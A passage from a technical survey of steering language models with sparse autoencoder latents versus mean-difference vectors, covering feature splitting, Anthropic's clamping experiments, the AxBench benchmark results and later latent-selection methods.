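The best decoder vector d for the remaining latent, whose value is z, minimises the average of ‖r − zd‖² over the training tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Setting the derivative to zero gives E[z(r − zd)] = 0, where E stands for the average over tokens, and therefore:

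d = E[zr] / E[z²]

Suppose the latent is either on or off, with z = 1 on a fraction p of tokens and z = 0 on the others. Then E[zr] is p times the average of r over the tokens where the latent is on, and E[z²] is p. Their ratio, d, is therefore the average of r over those tokens. If b also has its best value, r averages to zero over the tokens where the latent is off. The decoder vector is then exactly the difference in means between on and off tokens, computed on r instead of h.

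Real latents have graded values, and the formula gives a token with z = 10 ten times the weight of a token with z = 1, which favours clear cases. When Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent, the strongest were almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges and tourist attractions. A mean difference, by contrast, gives a passing mention as much weight as a whole paragraph on the subject. The sparsity penalty shortens d in this calculation but doesn't change its direction, since the penalty depends only on the vector's length.

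The subtraction in r matters more. Suppose baseball text moves the average activation by 4 along a direction shared by all sports and by 3 along a direction specific to baseball. The mean difference between baseball and ordinary text is then (4, 3). If the dictionary already has a sport latent that reconstructs (4, 0), only (0, 3) remains for the baseball latent, so its decoder vector has no component along the shared direction. Contrastive pairs could give the same direction if the negative examples were about other sports, so the other latents in the dictionary play the same role as those negative examples.

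A decoder direction therefore depends on the other latents in the dictionary. Training changes all the latents at once, so the formula describes a balance between them but doesn't give a procedure for finding them. There may be more than one such balance. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2026 study that, according to its title, found that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

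### How one concept splits over several latents

Representing a baseball token with separate sport and baseball latents requires a value of 4 from one and 3 from the other, which gives a sparsity penalty of 7λ. A single latent with the decoder direction (0.8, 0.6) and a value of 5 reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of 5λ. If the penalty counts active latents instead, it is still lower with the single latent, since only one is active instead of two. Both penalties therefore favour giving a common combination its own latent, provided the dictionary has room for it.

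Tennis and football may get their own latents for the same reason. Each would contain the shared sport component, so any two of these sport-specific latents would have a cosine of 0.64 if their specific components are at right angles. The cosine measures how well two directions line up, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for a right angle. The general sport latent may stop responding to baseball, even though its description suggests that it covers every sport.

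As expected, Templeton and colleagues found that larger dictionaries divided a concept among more latents. Their dictionary of 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the dictionary of 4 million had two, and the dictionary of 34 million had eleven. The new latents lay close to the original direction but represented more specific concepts. The researchers call this feature splitting. The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts missing from the smallest one, such as a group related to earthquakes.

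How common a concept must be to get its own latent depends on the number of live latents, those that activated at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, which left roughly 12 million live ones. A concept had an even chance of getting its own latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude 3 Sonnet could list them all. The dictionary could still represent the missing boroughs as combinations of latents. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state, which together specify New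 York City.

Feature splitting can make a single latent too narrow for steering. Suppose someone wants the model to talk about sport in general, but the dictionary has only eleven latents for particular sports. Each latent's direction has a component of 0.8 along a shared sport direction and 0.6 along an orthogonal direction specific to that sport. The average of the eleven directions has a cosine of 0.82 with each of them. Steering with the baseball latent would supply most of the sport component, but the model would probably talk about baseball.

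### The link between latents and the mean difference

The equation h = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ + e is true of every activation, because e is by definition whatever the latents leave out. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* starts from an equation of this form. Averaging it over the examples with the concept, averaging it again over those without, and subtracting gives:

mean difference = Σ Δzᵢ dᵢ + Δe

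Here Δzᵢ is the change in the average value of latent i, and Δe is the change in the average reconstruction error. The vector b cancels. The identity is exact even if the sparse autoencoder is badly trained, though Δe then accounts for more of the difference. Δzᵢ is negative for latents that are more active, on average, on the examples without the concept. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) propose computing a decomposition this way because passing the steering vector itself through the encoder gives misleading results.

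Suppose the concept changes two latents by 4 and 3. Their decoder directions have length 1, Δe has length 2, and all three are at right angles to each other. The mean difference then has length √(16 + 9 + 4), or about 5.39. The better single latent has a cosine of 4/5.39 = 0.74 with the mean difference, which is an angle of 42 degrees. Combining both latents in the proportion 4 to 3 raises the cosine to 5/5.39 = 0.93, or 22 degrees. Including both latents matters more than getting their proportion right, since equal amounts of each still give 0.92. No combination of the two gives 1, because Δe is at right angles to both.

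In practice, part of Δe may point along the decoder directions that represent the concept. Random errors largely cancel when averaged over many examples, but shrinkage does not, because it leaves part of each active latent's contribution in the error every time. A higher steering strength can make up for the part of Δe along these directions.

The identity also supports the suspicion that extreme clamping values compensate for missing latents. In the example, the better latent has to change by 29/4 = 7.25 to move an activation as far along the mean difference as the mean difference does, but it changes by only 4 in real examples. If a concept changed eleven latents equally, and their directions were all at right angles, each would have a cosine of 0.30 with the mean difference, and steering with one alone would take eleven times its usual change. Split latents have more similar directions,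 so they should need a smaller multiple.

Whether a cosine of 0.74 counts against the latent depends on what the latent leaves out. If the second latent represents an accidental difference between the examples, such as cheerfulness, then the first latent is a cleaner baseball direction than the mean difference. But if the second latent represents a part of baseball that the first does not cover, the first will be too weak on its own, and raising its strength may ruin the text before the concept appears. Sampling noise in the mean difference also lowers the cosine. A dictionary is trained on far more text than a set of contrastive pairs contains, so noise should affect a common latent much less, and a poor match with a noisy mean difference is weak evidence of how well the latent will steer.

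Early experiments on GPT-2-XL fit both possibilities. In *Activation Steering with SAEs*, Conmy and Nanda of Google DeepMind took steering vectors from existing work and looked for related latents. A single anger latent was a Pareto improvement on the anger vector, meaning that it did better on at least one of their two measures and worse on neither. Results for weddings were mixed, and the sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of the wedding vector steered slightly worse than the original.

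### Anthropic's experiments of 2024 and later findings

Most early evidence for steering with latents came from demonstrations on Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they clamped a latent for transport infrastructure to five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge in an answer that would not otherwise have included one. Another latent responded to functions that add numbers, including functions that only call another function to add them. When they clamped this latent to five times its maximum while the model read a function that multiplied 1 by 2, the model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum of its arguments.

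These demonstrations show that a latent can cause the behaviour its description suggests, even on text where it is normally inactive, but not how often this happens, because the researchers chose which latents to present. Templeton and colleagues informally compared latents with mean differences in seven cases where steering with a latent had worked. For each case, they built a mean difference from the one or two positive and negative texts that would have been enough to find the latent, then adjusted the strength by hand. The mean difference did about as well as the latent for gender bias and agreement. For secrecy, sycophancy, code errors, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine, only the latent steered usefully.

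The comparison favoured the latents in two ways. In all seven cases the latent was already known to work, and a mean difference from one or two examples is mostly noise. The researchers acknowledged the second problem, writing that with more data other methods might be as effective or more so.

In October 2024, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic published a more systematic test, on social bias, in *Evaluating Feature Steering*. They steered the model with each of 29 latents they had selected as related to social bias, and ran two bias tests covering 11 types of bias and two tests of general capability. Running every test on every latent let them check whether steering against one bias also affected others. The appendix includes sample outputs for a latent described as gender bias awareness. When asked to complete a sentence about a nurse, the unsteered model made the nurse a woman in three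 of its first four suggestions.

Anthropic called the results mixed. Steering worked within a range of strengths that the researchers called the "sweet spot". *Evaluation Feature Steering in LLMs*, a summary of the study, says that steering sometimes had off-target effects, but that a latent for neutrality reduced nine types of bias without making the text worse. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) says that Anthropic's steering reduced bias but worsened performance, and reports similar practical observations.

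Later work has found similar problems. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared prompting with Auto Steer, a feature-steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, on a wider range of behaviours. The tool showed promise but had significant trouble keeping the text coherent. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* examined steering against social bias in models before and after fine-tuning. Steering suppressed stereotyped answers as intended before fine-tuning, but afterwards it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. A single total score can miss this because it doesn't show which answers became less likely. This result concerns steering in general, so it is not a reason to prefer a mean difference to a latent.

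Another response has been to change how the dictionary is trained. *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity* (2025) introduces guided sparse autoencoders, which use labelled examples during training to tie chosen concepts to particular latents. This should keep a concept from being spread over many latents. In tests on toxicity, writing style and private attributes, the guided version allowed finer steering with less loss of quality. Like contrastive pairs, it requires someone to name the concepts in advance.

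## The AxBench comparison

Anthropic's informal comparison of latents with mean differences covered only seven concepts. AxBench compares the two on 500 concepts at each of four sites in two models, and scores prompting, fine-tuning and PCA the same way. Wu and colleagues built it because earlier benchmarks had covered only a few steering methods on small sets of tasks. On average, the mean difference steered better than the latents, which steered better than two PCA methods. Prompting steered much better than all of these.

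### Concepts and training examples

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from short descriptions of Gemma Scope latents that a language model had already written. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and 20 and 31 in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. *HyperSteer* (2025), a later paper that uses the same benchmark, lists descriptions such as "references to legal terminology" and "specific identifiers or entries in a structured data format".

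Each concept has 144 training examples, half of them positive. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini classifies the concept as ordinary text, code or mathematics, then answers 72 instructions of that type, including the concept in each answer. If the concept is baseball, an answer about how to boil an egg might compare the cooking time to an inning.

The 72 negative examples are answers to different instructions, of which about 70% concern text, 15% code and 15% mathematics. The Gemma model under test writes these answers from instructions that don't mention the concept. Wu and colleagues use the same negative examples for every concept to save money.

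Wu and colleagues compute the mean difference over all tokens of these 144 examples. The sparse autoencoder needs no examples, because each concept is the description of a latent, and that latent's decoder direction becomes the steering vector. A variant called SAE-A uses the examples instead of the descriptions to find the latent that best separates positive from negative texts, as measured by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

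### Scoring a steered answer

Wu and colleagues scale the mean difference and PCA directions to length 1 before steering. This removes the disadvantage of a short vector, which may have affected PCA in Im and Li's experiments. They then try 14 strengths. For each concept, they draw ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a collection of everyday requests, and the steered model answers them at every strength. GPT-4o mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F). They select the strength that scores best on five of the instructions and report its score on the other five.

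The overall score of an answer is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Suppose the model is asked to explain how to boil an egg while steered towards baseball. A fluent, relevant answer with one passing mention of baseball might get C = 1, I = 2 and F = 2, which gives 3/(1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. If the answer never mentions baseball, C is 0 and so is the overall score, even though the ordinary average of 0, 2 and 2 is 1.33. A fluent answer about baseball that ignores the question also scores 0, because I is 0.

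No answer can score between 0 and 1, because the lowest ratings without a zero are 1, 1 and 1, which give a score of 1. A method's average score therefore gives a range for the share of its answers that scored above zero. An average of 0.2, for example, means that the share is between 10% and 20%.

### Results

The table gives averages over the four sites. The prompting baseline puts an instruction to include the concept, written by GPT-4o mini, before the user's request. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a common fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the model's weights.

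| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE latent, chosen by AUROC | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear classifier | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The mean difference beat the latents, but both methods usually failed. At least 76% of answers steered with the mean difference scored zero, as did at least 83% of those steered with a latent chosen by its description. According to the paper's subtitle, "even simple baselines" outperform sparse autoencoders. For steering, the mean difference did, but PCA, LAT and the linear classifier all scored below the latents.

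Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*, which also covers steering, gives the scores for each site. It labels the steering scores as win rates, but they are averages on the 0 to 2 scale, and some exceed 1.

| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Mean difference | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
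| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| PCA | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 |

Most of the mean difference's lead over the latents comes from the earlier layer of each model, where it scored 0.12 and 0.13 higher. At the later layers, it scored only 0.03 and 0.02 higher. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared two other methods on 500 AxBench concepts, with an uncertainty of about 0.025 in either direction. If the uncertainty is similar here, the mean difference and the latents may be equally good at the later layers.

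Wu and colleagues also tested clamping, which scored 0.088, about half the score for adding the decoder direction. The two edits should have nearly the same effect under strong amplification, so the gap probably comes from the range of clamping values or from how the edit handled the reconstruction error. It is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

### ReFT-r1

Wu and colleagues introduced rank-1 representation fine-tuning (ReFT-r1), which learns one vector w for each concept by gradient descent. During training, it computes ReLU(h·w) for each token's activation h, averages the k largest values in the text, and adds w multiplied by that average to every activation. For example, if k is 2 and four tokens have values 6, 4, 1 and 0, the average is 5 and the method adds 5w to each activation.

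Training adjusts w so that the model, with this edit, gives a higher probability to the answers in the positive examples. A penalty on the values outside the top k reduces w's response to the rest of the text. The same vector must therefore both detect the concept and produce it. After training, ReFT-r1 steers by the standard addition, as the mean difference does.

ReFT-r1 scored more than twice as high as the mean difference, using the same edit, layers and training set. A single fixed vector can therefore steer far better than either the mean difference or a latent did, so most of their weakness must come from the directions themselves or the choice of strength. But better directions take more compute to find, because gradient descent needs many backward passes through the model for each concept.

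Wu and colleagues also released a ReFT-r1 dictionary for layer 20 of the 9B model. It has about 16,000 labeled directions, as many as a small sparse autoencoder has latents, and anyone can browse them on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring latents. Wu and colleagues took the labels from descriptions of Gemma Scope latents before training the directions, so this supervised dictionary still relied on an unsupervised one for its list of concepts.

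### The two PCA methods

AxBench's PCA method applies centred PCA to the positive examples alone. It can find a direction for baseball only if the tokens in baseball texts vary more in how much they concern baseball than in anything else, such as grammar or position in the sentence.

LAT pairs activations at random, scales each pair's difference to length 1, and applies PCA to the differences. The random pairing weakens the concept's contribution. At layer 20 of the 9B model, detection AUROC was 0.572 for LAT and 0.559 for PCA, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

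Wu and colleagues report that PCA and LAT gave much the same results with only the positive examples as with all of them. This suggests that the missing negatives are only part of the problem. If ordinary variation between tokens is much larger than the shift caused by the concept, including the shift doesn't change which component comes first.

Matched pairs would reduce that variation, but AxBench has none, since its positive and negative examples answer different instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore did not test pair PCA, so their low scores for PCA don't contradict the much better results that Ye and colleagues got by applying PCA to contrastive differences.

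### Detection and steering

For the detection test, Wu and colleagues score each text by the token with the strongest response. Besides ordinary negatives, the test includes hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense. For the concept of baseball, a hard negative might discuss the pitch of a musical note.

The linear classifier was one of the best detectors, with an AUROC of 0.940, but it steered worse than any other method in the table. This fits the earlier argument that classifier weights can point away from the concept. The mean difference had nearly the same AUROC and more than twice the steering score, so detection performance was a poor guide to which of these two would steer better.

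The results for latents also show that better detection does not necessarily improve steering. A latent detected the concept in its own description only moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.695. Choosing latents by their AUROC on labelled examples raised the average to 0.917, so for many descriptions the dictionary contained another latent that fitted better. But the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

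A method can also achieve a high AUROC on this test by responding to a concept's typical vocabulary. A classifier that only counts the words in a text, with no access to activations, reached 0.914. That vocabulary may have little to do with what leads the model to write about the concept.

### Fairness to latents and mean differences

The choice of concepts gives the latents one advantage, because every concept on the list has a latent whose description matches it. An independent list wouldn't guarantee a match.

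But errors in the descriptions count only against the latents. If a latent labelled "baseball" responds to tables of sports results, AxBench penalises it for failing to make the model write about baseball. The mean difference avoids this problem because it is computed from examples that fit the label. The detection scores suggest that such errors are common, which is one reason Jørgensen and Hansen relabelled the latents for their partial rebuttal.

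The latents may have another disadvantage, but only on the 2B model. Google trained that model's sparse autoencoders on its base version, whereas AxBench steers the instruction-tuned version, whose activations may differ. The 9B sparse autoencoders don't have this mismatch, yet the latents scored about the same on both models, averaging 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model. The mean difference averaged 0.238 and 0.240. The mismatch therefore seems to explain little of the gap between the two methods, unless some other difference between the models hides its effect.

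AxBench's training examples probably make the mean difference vector worse. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so the vector should include a difference in style between the two models. For a programming concept, all the positive examples involve code but only about 15% of the negative ones do, so the vector should also have a large component for code in general. These are inferences from the design, but they follow from the definition of the mean difference, which keeps every systematic difference between the two sets. Because the negative examples are the same for all concepts, much of the unwanted component should be the same too, and subtracting the average of the 500 vectors might remove some of it.

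The choice of tokens may also have hurt the mean difference. Wu and colleagues averaged activations over whole texts that already contained the concept, but in Ye and colleagues' tests, recording activations just before an answer worked better.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used the same type of concept list but removed the difference in authorship by having a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, write 72 pairs of answers per concept. Both answers in a pair respond to the same instruction, and only one expresses the concept. At layer 20 of the 2B model, the mean difference improved the overall score by more than 0.1 over the unsteered model. Neither version of the latents improved it that much, nor did PCA or LAT. The mean difference therefore still beats the latents on cleaner data, at least at this layer of this model.

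In AxBench, GPT-4o mini writes the positive examples and the steering prompts, and also rates the outputs. If it prefers its own style, its ratings would favour methods that learn to imitate its answers, such as LoRA and ReFT-r1, and perhaps prompting. This bias would matter less when comparing latents with mean differences, since neither is trained to reproduce those answers.

Choosing the strength using only five instructions further lowers the scores of weak methods. Suppose a direction, at its best strength, produces an answer scoring above zero one time in five. The chance that all five answers used for selection score zero is 0.8⁵, or 33%, and then the scores can't show that this strength is best. For a method that succeeds four times in five, the chance is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The averages for latents and mean differences are therefore probably lower than they could be with better tuning,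 while the averages for prompting are hardly affected.

*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) calls scores from this procedure "fair" and calls scores "oracle" if the strength is the best one on the test instructions themselves. An unlucky choice of strength can't lower an oracle score, but the score is usually too high because it is the highest of 14 noisy results. Papers that report different kinds of score on AxBench are therefore hard to compare.

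The benchmark also favours steering that inserts a topic into an answer. Its test instructions are unrelated to the concept, so a steered model does well if it can work legal terms or baseball into an answer about something else. Refusing a request or admitting uncertainty requires changing the whole answer, and a direction that inserts topics well may not do this well.

The overall score sets no minimum quality beyond nonzero ratings. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested whether this matters by counting only concepts whose relevance and fluency ratings reached a threshold. A moderate threshold of 1.0 made little difference. All 50 concepts still counted, and no method lost more than a tenth of its advantage over the unsteered model. Above 1.2 the losses rose sharply, especially for the methods that steered most strongly. By 1.7 no concept passed for every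 method, so the methods could no longer be compared on the same concepts.

### Later methods

Since 2025, the highest scores on AxBench have come from methods that optimize the steering edit for its effect on the model's output. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which learns from preferences between answers with and without the concept. RePS still steers with a single direction, and its average score over the four sites is 0.720, three times the mean difference's average.

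*HyperSteer* trains a separate network to produce a steering vector from a concept's description and the model's current activations, so a new concept needs no examples. Stanford NLP's leaderboard has HyperSteer scores for only two of the four sites. On those two, HyperSteer averages 0.917 and prompting averages 0.903. The leaderboard's overall average for prompting, 0.894, covers all four sites.

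*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with a trained network. The method, FLAS, moves an activation in three small steps, and the network computes the direction of each step from the current activation, the earlier tokens and the description of the concept. The table shows scores at layer 20, separately for concepts that appeared in training and for new ones.

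| Method | 2B, trained concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, trained concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAS | 1.025 | 1.015 | 1.185 | 1.113 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| RePS | 0.606 | – | 0.892 | – |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | – | 0.322 | – |
| SAE latent | 0.151 | – | 0.191 | – |

FLAS beat prompting in all four columns using the same strength for every concept, although its lead on new concepts in the 9B model was only 0.022. HyperSteer fell well behind prompting on new concepts. With one step instead of three, FLAS scored 0.837 on new concepts in the 2B model, still above prompting, so its advantage depends only partly on the curved path. It also depends on a large training set. FLAS overtook prompting on new concepts only once the number of training concepts reached a threshold somewhere between 1,900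 and 5,500.

Tuning can also improve baselines a lot. Wu and colleagues' LoRA scored 0.641 at layer 20 of the 2B model. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* reports 0.914 for LoRA on the same model after tuning each method on the steering score. The original ranking of the trained methods may therefore partly reflect how well each was tuned.

The AxBench score also leaves out most side effects. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on eleven measures of harm to the model's other abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method put more of the concept into the answers than prompting did without also causing more harm on average. The steering methods included the one from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which trains steering to mimic the effect of a prompt and had beaten prompting on the AxBench score.

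In their figures for 50 concepts at layer 20 of the 2B model, the mean difference raised the concept rating by 0.31 points but lowered relevance by 0.27 and fluency by 0.26. Prompting raised the concept rating by 0.96 and lowered relevance by 0.11 and fluency by 0.01. FLAS raised the concept rating by 1.06 but lowered relevance by 0.67. When Yang and colleagues gave the instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, prompting kept all of its improvement in the overall score, while the mean difference kept 46% and FLAS 43%.

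Steering has a clearer advantage over prompting when the aim is to keep a concept out of the answers. A user can write a request that overrides a prompt forbidding the concept, but cannot edit the model's activations that way. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* found that RePS withstood prompt-based attacks that defeated prompt-based defences.

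## Re-tests with better-chosen latents

AxBench chose latents whose descriptions matched the target concepts. Its low scores for latents could therefore mean that decoder directions steer badly, or that descriptions don't reliably identify the ones that steer well. Since May 2025, several groups have repeated the benchmark or run similar tests with latents chosen in other ways. They report higher scores, but part of the increase comes from changes to the scoring and the list of concepts.

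### Input and output scores

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give every latent two scores. Both depend on what they call the latent's logit lens tokens, the 20 tokens that its decoder direction would favour most if it reached the end of the model unchanged. The logit lens finds these tokens by multiplying the decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses after its last layer to score each possible next token.

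The input score measures whether a latent responds to these same tokens. In each of 20 to 100 sentences that activate the latent strongly, they find the token where the activation peaks:

input score = share of peak tokens that are also logit lens tokens

The output score measures whether amplifying the latent makes the model more likely to write them. Arad and colleagues run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," and find the logit lens token that the model ranks highest. If that token has rank r and probability p, and the vocabulary has V tokens, they compute:

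P = (1 − r/V) p

They repeat this with the latent strongly amplified, and subtract:

output score = P(amplified) − P(normal)

For a token near the top of the ranking, r/V is almost zero, so P is almost equal to p. A word such as "hair" is very unlikely after "In my experience," in the normal run, so the output score is roughly the probability of the latent's best token when the latent is amplified. The calculation takes about six seconds per latent and needs no labelled examples.

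One latent at layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model continued "She saw a" by repeating "school" many times. The later layers apparently responded as if the previous word were "primary" and predicted what usually follows. A latent at layer 22 with logit lens tokens for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model write about a girl with messy hair in a crowd.

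A latent can therefore detect a concept without making the model produce it, because later layers may use the latent's direction as information about text the model has already read. Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Few latents scored high on both, and those that did often promoted words that go with the concept. For example, a latent for "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

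Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found the same mismatch with a different method. They had a language model agent describe what activates a latent and what the latent promotes, then test and revise both descriptions. The two descriptions differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents for which both were reliable. They illustrate this with a latent that responds to cats and promotes words such as "cute" and "lovely". They also report that selecting latents with their method gave better steering on AxBench than selecting them by output score.

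*Look Before You Steer* (2026) kept only latents that were more active on task prompts than on neutral ones and that measurably changed the model's next-token probabilities. In a 9-billion-parameter model, 2.7% of the latents kept at layer 20 and 46% of those kept at layer 36 still did not steer within the range of strengths tested. Choosing a late layer therefore does not guarantee successful steering, even though high output scores are more common there.

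### Filtering by output score

Arad and colleagues first tested the output score by counting how often a latent's logit lens tokens appeared in short texts steered with that latent. The average text contained 0.5 to 0.6 of these tokens when no latents were filtered out, and 1.1 to 1.4 when only latents that scored above 0.9 were kept. Removing the same number of latents at random made no significant difference. The test is partly circular, because the output score is based on the same 20 tokens.

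AxBench is a more independent test because its judge rates how well the output expresses the concept in the latent's description. Arad and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with the benchmark's own latents and dropped those with low output scores.

| Latents included | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| All, as scored by Wu and colleagues | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| All, as scored by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
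| Output score of at least 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| Output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe a two- to threefold improvement that makes latents competitive with supervised methods. A large part of that improvement came before they filtered out any latents. The filter contributed only 0.083 of the 0.330 rise in score at layer 31, but 0.253 of the 0.355 rise at layer 20.

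Arad and colleagues suggest that their unfiltered scores differ from the original ones because they drew different instructions or because the judge is unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Another likely cause is the order of averaging. AxBench combines the three ratings of each answer and then averages over answers, while Arad and colleagues average each rating over five answers and then combine the averages. Suppose a model is steered toward baseball. One answer is all about baseball but ignores the question, and is rated 2 for concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency. Another answers the question without mentioning baseball, and is rated 0, 2 and 2. AxBench scores both answers 0, so their average is 0. Averaging each rating first gives 1, 1 and 2, which combine to 1.2. Averaging first never gives a lower score than AxBench's method.

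The scores for the filtered latents are therefore not comparable with the scores Wu and colleagues reported for the mean difference. At layer 31, even the unfiltered latents scored more than twice as high on the new scale as the mean difference had on the old one. Arad and colleagues did not rerun the mean difference.

The filter also removes concepts from the test. If the baseball latent has a low output score, the latents' average no longer includes baseball, while the average for the mean difference still covers all 500 concepts. In the sample from all layers, a threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of the latents. The output score can identify concepts that a dictionary steers well, but someone who needs one of the other concepts still has no good latent for it.

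### Interpretability as a guide

Another plausible way to choose latents is to prefer those with a clear meaning. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a related idea on whole autoencoders in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 sparse autoencoders for three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to about 820 active latents per token. They measured interpretability by having a language model describe each latent from example passages, then use the description to predict which of 14 new passages would activate the latent. For each autoencoder, they averaged the accuracy over 100 latents and compared it with the average AxBench score for steering with the same latents.

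The more interpretable autoencoders steered somewhat better. Kendall's coefficient, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.298. Without ties, that would mean the more interpretable autoencoder in a pair also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest autoencoders, at 0.54, and absent or slightly negative among the densest. Because the comparison is between autoencoders, it doesn't directly show whether the more interpretable latents within one autoencoder steer better.

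Wang and colleagues then chose latents by how much amplifying them changes the probability of the model's most likely next token. Unlike the output score, this measure does not depend on which tokens the latent should promote.

| Latents | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Change in top probability | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

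These figures are better evidence for the output score than the first AxBench test, because Wang and colleagues combined the ratings in AxBench's original order. Choosing latents by output score raised the steering score by 71% to 80%. Their own measure improved on the output score by 30% on average in this table, although they report an average of 52.52%. The comparison favors their measure, because they tried several cut-offs for each autoencoder and kept the one that steered best. They used the same number of latents for the output score, without searching for its best cut-off.

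Even after selection, the latents scored 0.289 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, below the 0.322 that AxBench reported for the mean difference at the same layer. The comparison is rough because the concepts and dictionaries were different, but it doesn't suggest that selection alone makes latents much better than the mean difference.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that interpretability stops mattering once the best latents have been selected. They base this on a coefficient of −0.069 between an autoencoder's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. But the more interpretable autoencoders had higher steering scores on average before selection, which makes a large percentage gain harder. They could therefore still steer better after selection, even with a coefficient near zero.

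### Neighbouring latents

Choosing one latent at a time can also fail because a dictionary often splits a concept across several similar latents. Many methods therefore rank latents by how differently they respond to positive and negative examples, then steer with a weighted sum of the top k. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that increasing k soon stopped helping and sometimes made steering worse. They also tested 32 mixtures, each combining the top 50 latents with 50 drawn at random from the next 100. Some beat the top 100, though with 32 attempts a few would probably do so by luck.

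To remedy this, they go down the ranking and, for each latent, also include the candidates whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity to its own. Less similar neighbours get less weight, and the total number of latents stays the same. This improved the average success rate for all four ranking methods on three tasks in two models. The gain was usually about one percentage point and at most 4.5. In a separate test on reducing toxic language with Gemma 2 2B, replacing the neighbours with random candidates lowered success by 2 to 6 points, so similarity to a high-ranked latent does help predict which latents are useful for steering.

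The neighbours' descriptions complicate the explanation. As feature splitting would predict, a latent described as expressing strong frustration or anger had a neighbour for profanity, but their cosine similarity was only 0.20. A latent for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a cosine similarity of 0.44. Either the descriptions are wrong or similar directions can represent quite different things.

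### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen started with the latents and looked for better labels among the tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. They used 11 forums on subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports, and treated each latent as a detector for each tag. The detector flags a post if the latent is active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens.

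To measure how well a latent matches a tag, they count true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). The usual summary, F1, is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), but it depends on how common the tag is. Jørgensen and Hansen use a calibrated version:

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + k·FP + FN), where k = (1 − π₀)π / (π₀(1 − π))

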